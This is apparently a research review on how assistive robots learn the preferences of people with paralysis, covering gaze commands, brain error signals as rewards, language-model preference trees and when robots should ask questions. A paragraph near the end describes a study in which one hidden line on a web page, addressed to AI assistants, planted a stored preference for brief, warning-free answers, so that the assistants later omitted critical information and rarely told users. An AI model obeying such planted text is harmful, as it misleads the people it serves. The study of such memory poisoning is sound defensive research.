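A dwell time reduces accidental selections but slows every deliberate one. Suppose the man's idle glances at an on-screen "farther away" button last 0.3 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution. Of 200 such glances, about 38 would last longer than half a second, 7 longer than one second, and probably none longer than two. But with a two-second dwell time, a cup approaching at 5 cm per second moves 10 cm before his command takes effect. A confirmation signal allows a shorter dwell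 time. For example, the button could light up after half a second, and the robot would act only if he also gave a soft puff. An accidental command would then require both a long idle glance and an unintended puff, but he needs a second input that works.

Safeguards such as dwell times, which require a user to look at an object for a set period before the robot responds, work better when gaze is a command than when it is feedback. A dwell time separates a glance from a stare, but it doesn't show why the user is staring. A user may stare at a cup because they want it or because they think it is about to spill.

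*ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) lets a robot learn what each user's gaze means. Twelve people with an average age of 21 used their gaze, tracked by a webcam, to make a simulated wheelchair-mounted arm press light switches and reach for bottles. The software had already been trained on such tasks, so it only had to learn which behaviour went with which gaze. After each attempt, the user pressed a button to report success or failure. When an attempt succeeded, the software also treated the failed attempts just before it as requests for the same task. This works if people keep trying for the same thing, but if a user gives up on one bottle and takes another, the robot learns that looking at the first bottle means the user wants the second.

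The comparison system learned only from the gaze of people watching videos of the robot. Over 50 attempts, or about 11 minutes, most participants succeeded more often with ASHA. This may be because people use their gaze differently when they command the robot than when they watch it, although changes in lighting or head position could also have contributed. One participant looked at the target throughout, while another looked as far left or right as possible until the arm arrived. Some exaggerated their gaze to correct the arm.

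The paper reports no motor impairments among the participants. ASHA also updates how it interprets the user's gaze, not which robot motions it treats as good. Users give feedback by deliberately pressing a button, which a sip-and-puff user could replace with one breath.

Gaze could serve as feedback if people look at a robot differently when it fails. Two papers from 2025, *Gazing at failure* and *Real-time detection of robot failures using gaze dynamics in collaborative tasks*, investigate this, and *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studies human reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory. An obvious failure, such as a dropped cup, probably changes where people look. A cup that stops 10 cm too close may not, because the user would be looking at it anyway.

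### From a brain response to a reward

An error-related potential is an involuntary brain response, measurable on the scalp, to an event the person perceives as a mistake. In choice tasks, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips about 80 milliseconds after the error, and a larger rise follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds, according to *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026).

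*Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators, an inverse reinforcement learning approach* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021) used this response to teach an arm how closely it could pass an obstacle. All 13 participants were able-bodied and aged 20 to 34. Eight sent the arm back and forth across a table past a wine glass. The other five had it pick up and place objects among several obstacles. They started each motion by pushing a joystick, and the robot steered around the obstacle by itself. If they feared a collision, they let go of the joystick and the arm swerved away.

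The researchers first recorded about 400 motions per person over 40 minutes. For each motion, the software randomly chose the safety margin and how strongly the arm reacted to the obstacle, and these two settings determined the path. Participants let go during about 110 of the motions. The researchers used these recordings to train a personal decoder to distinguish the half second of brain activity after a release from a half-second sample of an accepted motion. In use, the decoder estimates the probability that the person has perceived an error 32 times per second, each time using the latest half second of activity.

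Such a decoder might detect the hand letting go, or the sight of the arm swerving, instead of the person's judgement. In a control experiment with usable data from six people, participants also watched motions while a researcher held the joystick and never released it. Participants rated each motion afterwards. Their average response to motions they disliked correlated at 0.87 with their response when they held the joystick themselves. The researchers had shifted the signals in time to align them, which makes them look more alike, but the result still suggests that the response can appear without the person acting.

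The robot then treats its own motions as demonstrations of varying quality. Each motion i gets a weight:

wᵢ = 1 − P(error)

Next, the software infers a reward from the weighted motions. It describes each point on a path by its closeness to the centre of the obstacle, on three scales of different widths, and looks for the reward that maximises

L = Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ

where Lᵢ measures how well the reward explains motion i. Motions that provoked no error response therefore have the most influence. Finally, the software searches for the two settings whose path best matches the learned reward. It needs three or five motions to start, and each calculation takes 10 to 40 seconds.

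Suppose the arm carries the man's cup past a vase at distances of 4, 8 and 12 cm, and the decoder estimates error probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. A weighted average, much simpler than the full method, shows their effect:

(0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.8 × 12) / 1.7 = 9.4 cm

With equal weights, the result would be 8 cm. If the decoder misread his reaction to the widest pass and gave it a weight of 0.3, the result would be 8.3 cm, so a single mistake has a limited effect. But an average always lies within the range of the motions he has seen, so if he wanted 20 cm, these three passes could not reveal it.

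A brain response also doesn't indicate how the robot should change its motion. If the user disliked the arm's speed but the robot can adjust only its path around the vase, it will adjust the path. Bobu and colleagues' filter for missing features would not catch this mistake, because it detects wasted effort and a brain response takes no effort.

### What the participants' robots learned

The decoders were 83% accurate when the researchers specified the moment to examine, but 70% accurate when they ran continuously during the robot's motion. Both figures measure agreement with the joystick releases. In the first experiment, participants accepted an average of 61 motions and rejected 11 while the robot was adapting. If the 70% is the share of motions classified correctly, a decoder that never reported an error would have scored higher, at 85%.

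Participants corrected the robot far less often once it used the learned settings. In the first experiment, they corrected 27% of motions beforehand (60 of 224) and 3% afterwards (9 of 336). In the second, the share fell from 21% to 8%. One participant's learned paths passed closer to the glass than another's. Each participant's learned settings were more like the ones they had accepted during calibration than the ones they had rejected.

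The fall in corrections is weak evidence that the brain signal helped, because the earlier motions used random settings. Averaging a few random paths removes the extremes, so a robot that gave every motion equal weight might also have needed fewer corrections. The differences between participants are more informative, because those with less accurate decoders let go of the joystick more often (r = −0.66), as one would expect if the signal influenced the paths.

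The man with the cup could not calibrate such a decoder by releasing a joystick. He could rate each motion afterwards, as in the control experiment, but 400 ratings is a lot of work for someone who answers with his breath. Batzianoulis and colleagues suggest that an eye tracker could replace the joystick for choosing targets. However, they asked participants to restrict blinks and eye movements because these contaminate the recording. Participants also sat outside the arm's reach for safety, whereas a wheelchair-mounted arm moves beside its user.

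### Other experiments with error potentials

Short, separate actions are easier to decode than continuous motion. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) used error potentials as the only reward while an arm learned which of three hand gestures meant left, right or forward. Seven people taught a simulated arm and seven taught a real one, including two who did both. The decoders' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on errors and on correct actions, was 91% in simulation and 90% with the real arm. Individual results with the real arm ranged from 73% to 98%, but these figures depend on only four to seven mistakes by the arm per person. The paper reports no motor impairments among the participants, and the task required working hands.

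Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of error potentials in human-robot collaboration, all conducted in laboratories. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%, and the lowest figure came from a test on two people. One study found that high mental workload weakened error potentials, and another found that boredom did too. A user who is concentrating on sip commands and control modes has a high workload, and one who has watched the arm make dozens of deliveries may be bored. So although producing an error potential takes no effort, its absence may not mean that the user saw no error.

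In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to place a can without hitting other objects. At each step, they rewarded it with 1 − P(error), where P(error) is the probability of an error estimated from brain recordings. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 54% for an arm given a detailed hand-written reward. An arm rewarded only for finishing, with penalties for collisions, never succeeded. The recordings came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot, so the experiment shows that an arm can learn from a noisy error signal, but not that it can learn a viewer's preferences.

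*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports faster learning for a seven-jointed arm, using decoders trained on earlier recordings. The success rate depended on how much weight the human feedback received.

### When half the alarms are false

Even with an accurate decoder, half or more of the alarms can be false if the robot rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the man objects to 10 of the arm's next 100 motions, and the decoder is right 90% of the time on both errors and correct motions. It detects 9 of the 10 errors but also raises 9 false alarms on the 90 correct motions, so half of its 18 alarms are false.

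| Share of motions that are errors | Alarms that are real, 90% accurate decoder | Alarms that are real, 70% accurate decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 21% |
| 2% | 16% | 5% |

In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20 to 35% of trials. An arm that someone uses every day should make fewer mistakes, and as it improves, a larger share of the decoder's alarms will be false. If the robot learns equally from every alarm, it will eventually start to unlearn motions that the user likes.

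Repeated alarms are better evidence of a real error if the false alarms are independent. In the 10% row, a second alarm for the same kind of motion raises the probability of a real error from 50% to 90%. Repetition doesn't help if the same harmless event, such as a loud motor, triggers an error potential every time.

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues made false alarms less harmful by having the robot learn mainly from actions that provoked no error response. The robot received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no error in either of two overlapping stretches of brain activity, and 0 otherwise. The zero had little effect on the robot's choices, so a false alarm mostly just kept the robot from learning from a good action. With the real arm, the decoders detected 87% of errors and correctly passed 93% of good actions on average. The arm made about five errors in 60 actions, so nearly half of the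 alarms were probably false, while about 99% of the actions without an alarm were correct.

Failing to learn from one of the man's brain signals also does little harm, because his next reaction requires no breath, whereas undoing a wrong update might take him several breaths. A robot should therefore need stronger evidence to learn from his brain signals than from his sips.

### Reactions and decisions

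For someone with severe paralysis, brain signals have the advantages of requiring no movement and arriving quickly. Batzianoulis and colleagues' decoders detected an error 0.76 seconds after the joystick release on average, while the man needs 4.4 seconds to react and change modes. According to Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, the main advantage of error potentials is that the brain evaluates the situation without the person necessarily being aware of it.

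That lack of awareness is also a drawback, because an error potential marks a mismatch with what the person expected, which may differ from what they want. Suppose the arm has stopped the cup 5 cm from the man's face for months and one day stops it at 15 cm, the distance he has always wanted. He may be surprised, and a robot that learns from his surprise would go back to 5 cm. He may also have grown so used to the 5 cm stop that it no longer produces an error potential, although he still dislikes it. Batzianoulis and colleagues found no change in how often people released the joystick over the 40-minute calibration, but 40 minutes is too short to show what happens over months.

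People also produce error potentials when they notice their own mistakes, which are common with sip-and-puff control. If a weak sip lowers the cup by accident, the robot could wrongly attribute the user's reaction to its own motion. It could use the timing of the reaction to avoid this. An error potential just after a breath suggests that the device misread the breath or that the user gave the wrong one, so the robot could leave that command out of its training data.

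A deliberate correction also lets the user overrule his own reaction. He may flinch when the arm passes close to a vase and still prefer the short route, because he is thirsty or wants to get used to the arm. With a sip-and-puff device, he can choose not to send a correction. He can't easily hold back an error potential, so the robot will adapt to a fear he has decided to ignore unless he can switch off the learning.

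One compromise is for the robot to ask the user whether something was wrong each time the decoder detects a possible error from his brain signals, and to change its behaviour only if he gives one soft puff. Whether this saves effort depends on the decoder's accuracy. Suppose he dislikes 10 of 100 motions, each correction takes him four breaths, and the robot can fix a problem by itself once he has confirmed it. Correcting all ten himself takes 40 breaths. With a 90% accurate decoder, and counting one breath for every answer, he answers 18 questions and corrects one missed error, which takes 22 breaths. With a 70% accurate decoder, he answers 34 questions and corrects three missed errors, which takes 46 breaths, more than he would need without the decoder.

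## Asking users with paralysis what they prefer

A robot can also ask people how they want it to behave, before they have to correct it. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) let people with paralysis answer in their own words. A large language model then turned the answers into settings for the robot's speed, notification frequency and distance from the user.

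### From a remark to a setting

The software takes in the user's background (such as diagnosis, mobility aids and input devices), the phases of the task, the settings the robot can change, and the user's comments after watching the robot work with its default settings. For each phase, the language model sorts the background and comments into categories from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, which therapists use to describe what a person can do and what limits them. It then writes a default for each setting, with exceptions and reasons. If the man with the cup said that the arm came at his face too fast, the model might set the speed to medium by default and low on the approach, and give the reason that he feels unsafe.

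Next, the model turns this list into a decision tree for each setting. Each tree consists of yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the robot is approaching the user, and every branch ends in a permitted value. An ordinary planner reads the trees, so the language model never moves the robot directly.

Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently, the software repeats the process ten times. A second model, from another company, scores the resulting trees for structural faults, such as a branch that leads nowhere, and the software keeps the best one. If all ten trees have faults, a person has to review them. The second model does not check whether the trees match what the user wanted.

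### Ten people and a simulated kitchen

Shankar and colleagues recruited ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, with an average age of 45. On the Functional Independence Measure, a clinical scale, they averaged 48.1 out of 91 for motor tasks and 33.9 out of 35 for communication and social cognition. The participants watched videos of a wheeled robot fetching objects in a simulated kitchen and placing them near a user. A hidden human operator drove the arm, while the robot handled its own navigation and notifications. The researchers left out feeding and direct handovers, so the results don't cover movements such as bringing a cup to someone's face.

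Each participant tried three ways of stating preferences:

| | Questionnaire | Pairwise comparison | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants did | chose a level for the settings in seven situations | chose the better of two configurations, up to 153 times | commented on each phase by speech or text |
| Average time | 4 min 10 s | stopped at 30 min, after about 41 comparisons | 6 min 16 s |

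Participants rated the workload of answering freely lower than that of pairwise comparison on every part of the NASA questionnaire. This is a weak test, because at their pace all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Shankar and colleagues argue that even methods that select the most informative pairs are too demanding for these users, but they did not test such a method.

The ordinary questionnaire was a stronger alternative. It was two minutes faster, and participants rated it slightly lower for effort and frustration, though higher for mental and physical demand. The researchers attribute the effort and frustration results to one participant who gave free answers straight after the exhausting comparisons. With ten participants and no significance tests, the study can't show which method is easier.

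Two experts traced all 42 preferences on the model's lists into the decision trees and found no errors. Participants agreed that the resulting settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the policies safe and faithful to the users' wishes. The therapists' 90% agreement means their ratings usually fell within one point of each other, not that 90% of the policies were correct. Nobody had yet run the policies on the robot during real daily activities or compared them with settings from the questionnaire.

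### What users say about being interpreted

Some robots infer preferences from behaviour without asking the user. Gupta and colleagues analysed comments from the 43 people who tried the feeding robots WAFFLE and CRAFTT, only two of whom had motor impairments. Of the comments about responsiveness, 11 of 15 for WAFFLE and 13 of 15 for CRAFTT described feeling in control when the robot reacted to the person. One of the two participants with impairments said, "I'm in control of the meal."

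A few others preferred a version that brought the spoon when they opened their mouths, because this was a clearer signal that they could give on purpose. Some felt they had to stay "unnaturally still" while using WAFFLE, which would be a serious problem for someone with spasms.

Gupta and colleagues recommend implicit cues for tasks that require repeated small decisions or where comfort matters, provided that users can predict how the robot will respond. They advise designers to balance adaptation with predictability, and they suggest that an explicit safety override could supplement the implicit cues. The feeding robot in the original paper, *WAFFLE* (2025), gives users some explicit control by letting them choose how assertive it is.

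Gupta and colleagues also suggest that people who would otherwise need a caregiver may still feel in control of a somewhat unreliable robot. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) offers some indirect support, since participants with milder mobility limitations seemed to expect more of a feeding robot. But users who tolerate an error to avoid waiting for help have not approved of it.

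Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, asked six people with disabilities to imagine a robot that would help them eat in restaurants. They wanted it to check in with them only occasionally, and one suggested a teaching mode for showing it their preferences. Another thought an aide could explain what the user had meant when the robot got it wrong. Participants wanted the robot to learn their needs, but not their disabilities. This conflicts with Shankar and colleagues' method, which gives the language model the user's diagnosis at the start.

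Two care recipients each personalised a feeding robot over three meals in the in-home study in *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025). Care recipients consulted for *FEAST* wanted the robot to keep adapting from meal to meal, in ways they could understand and predict.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) combines inference about a user's preferences with questions to the user. The software compares the tasks people do themselves with those they give to the robot, rating each on 15 demands such as reaching, bending and memory. When someone makes a vague request, such as help with the laundry, a model proposes up to ten tasks. The software multiplies each task's relevance by the estimated chance that this person would want help with it, then asks about the tasks with the highest scores. A task with a relevance of 0.6 and a chance of 0.8 scores 0.48, so it ranks above one with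 a relevance of 0.9 and a chance of 0.3, which scores 0.27.

The researchers ran ten trials of each of three laundry scenarios. In 29 of the 30 trials, at least one of the top two suggestions was useful and suited to the person's past requests. Generating the candidate suggestions took about a minute, or a little over 20 seconds with a faster setting that succeeded in 25 trials. The scenarios used videos, and the researchers have not yet run a user study. The method may also work poorly for people with severe paralysis. Someone who does almost nothing unaided gives the software few examples of tasks they prefer to do themselves, and someone who finds it tiring to ask may leave a task undone even though they would prefer it done.

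### Checking a correction before storing it

When the man moves the cup from 5 to 15 cm, the robot can obey at once and then ask, "Keep the cup this far away from now on?" Assistants that take spoken instructions already separate lasting wishes from temporary ones. The rule in *CarryOn* (2026) stores an instruction to cook two eggs from now on, but not a request for no salt this time. *Jarvis* (2026), a voice assistant, saves a preference only if a model gives it a score of at least 0.8 for being an explicit statement of a lasting fact or a request to remember one.

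A user can't specify "always" or "today" with a sip on a sip-and-puff control, so the robot has to include those words in its question. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treats a user's factual correction as a hypothesis until an agent's observations confirm or contradict it, but no sensor can confirm or contradict a preference. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) describes a robot that asked for confirmation before changing a stored record that a user had contradicted. It also warns that a preference inferred from a smile is weaker evidence than one the person states.

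Whether the robot should ask the user depends on how certain it already is. Answering takes the user one breath, repeating a correction that the robot failed to learn takes four, and undoing a wrong update takes 12.

| Probability that the lesson is right | Expected cost of learning without asking | Expected cost of not learning | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 | 0.4 | 1 | don't learn |
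| 60% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1 | ask |
| 95% | 0.6 | 3.8 | 1 | learn |

With these figures, asking is worthwhile when the probability is between 25% and about 92%. The table assumes that the device always reads the answer correctly. If it misreads one answer in ten, asking at 60% takes 1.7 breaths on average, including the resulting mistakes, which is still better than the alternatives. If it misreads three in ten, asking takes 3.2 breaths, and the robot would do better to leave its behaviour unchanged and wait for another correction. The robot should therefore assign "yes" and "no" to the breaths that the device reads most reliably for this user. If he doesn't answer, the robot can keep the cup at 15 cm for today and store nothing.

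The wording of the question also matters, because he may answer "no" if he wants the greater distance only for hot drinks, and the robot would then need a second question to learn that. A question also shows the user what the robot has learned. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), robots chose questions partly to show this, and participants could tell which parts of the task the robot was still unsure about and when it was ready to use. If the robot asked the man whether to keep the cup lower, he would know that it had misunderstood him.

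The timing of a robot's questions affects the burden on the user. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared household robots that asked during a task, robots that asked afterwards, and teaching led by the user. Overall workload was about the same, but questions during the task had the highest interruption score (3.20, against 2.28 for questions afterwards). Questions afterwards required people to recall the situation. In the cup example, a good time to ask would be after the cup has stopped and before the man starts to drink, while he can still see the distance the robot is asking about.

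### When an answer costs too much

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, measured how tiring a feeding robot's questions are. In an online study, 14 people with mobility limitations, three therapists imitating such limitations and 89 people without them answered questions while doing other tasks. They chose from lists, drew boxes around food or explained why the robot had failed to pick something up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average workload was 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists combined, and 0.36 for the people without limitations. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group.

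The researchers trained a model to predict workload from the type and timing of the questions, then used it to decide when the robot should ask how to pick up a piece of food. The robot compares its two most promising methods and asks if

(r₂ + b₂) − (r₁ − b₁) > w · L

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predicted success rates of the best and second-best methods, b₁ and b₂ are their margins of uncertainty, L is the predicted workload and w is its weight. If the predictions are 60% and 50%, each with a margin of 15 points, the left side is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. With w = 0.4, the robot asks the user if the predicted workload is 0.4 but acts alone if it is 0.6.

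Simulations show a drawback of this rule:

| Data used to predict workload | Share of foods the robot asked about | Pick-up score |
|---|---|---|
| People without mobility limitations | 87% | 0.67 |
| Both groups | 67% | 0.50 |
| People with mobility limitations and therapists | 33% | 0.34 |

A robot that always asked scored 0.73, compared with 0.29 for one that never asked. The robot spared people with mobility limitations from questions, but it picked up their food less efficiently. Making questions easier to answer would reduce this trade-off. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) choose questions partly by how easy they are to answer.

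In a test with a real arm, 19 people answered by voice. The selective robot had 26% higher success than one that never asked, and it increased workload 47% less than one that always asked. Only one participant had a mobility limitation, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, who rated the workload as low with every robot. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this person was used to asking for help every day. The participant also said wearing sensors to measure workload would add stress.

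*PACT* (2026) uses a simpler measure that divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time without asking scores 0.80. If asking one question every ten steps raises its accuracy to 95%, it scores 0.86, but if it has to ask every five steps to reach 95%, it scores only 0.79. The formula counts every question equally, whether the user answers with a word or with several breaths.

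A robot that asks for help at the best moments may be harder to predict. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), which did not involve assistive robots, found that a learned rule for requesting help reduced workload, but participants trusted alerts triggered by a fixed threshold slightly more.

### Preferences that are hard to state

Shankar and colleagues tested only people who could speak or type. Their system handled speech-recognition errors caused by mild slurring, but they expect more trouble with severe speech impairments. The questionnaire might well be easier than free answers for a sip-and-puff user who cannot speak. It has at most 21 choices, covering three settings in seven situations, and the user could select low, medium or high for each with one breath. The free answers averaged 73 words, which would take hundreds of breaths to type letter by letter.

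Some preferences are also hard to put into words. Gupta and colleagues note that people find comfort difficult to articulate, especially while the robot is moving, and one CRAFTT participant could explain a preference only as a "gut feeling". The man may be unable to say how the cup should slow down as it approaches, but still recognise the right motion when he sees it. The robot could show him two versions of the motion and let him choose with one breath.

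A language model can also fill gaps in users' answers with preferences that nobody stated. The shortest free answer in Shankar and colleagues' study was four words, but the software still had to produce a tree for all three settings. The therapists marked the software down for not adjusting settings from a diagnosis alone, before the user had commented. Kashyap and colleagues' participants used an image generator to illustrate their ideas, but the researchers chose not to analyse the pictures because such models can add details the participants never mentioned.

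Once stored, an invented preference can be hard to notice. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a web page contained one line with a hidden agenda, addressed to AI assistants. After summarising the page, two chat assistants always recorded that the user wanted short answers without warnings. Later, 93% of one assistant's answers and 84% of the other's left out something critical, and the assistants almost never told the user. A robot could reduce this risk by storing the user's own words beside each setting and asking the user about any setting that has none.

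No study appears to have compared what people with paralysis say they want with the corrections the same people make. Shankar and colleagues collected statements but no corrections. Mehta and Losey combine corrections with choices between motions to learn one reward, but do not test whether the two agree. Other experiments assigned participants an objective, so they had no preference of their own to state. Li and colleagues did this in their study of two arms carrying a grocery bag because they could not measure what users privately wanted. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also assigned objectives, in an experiment with typed corrections.

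Researchers could easily run the comparison by asking users how far away a cup should stop, letting them correct a real arm over several days, and then asking about any difference. If the man says 15 cm but keeps stopping the cup at 10 cm, he may have changed his mind on seeing the real distance, or he may have run out of breath. To find out, the robot could move the cup to 15 cm itself and ask him which distance he prefers.
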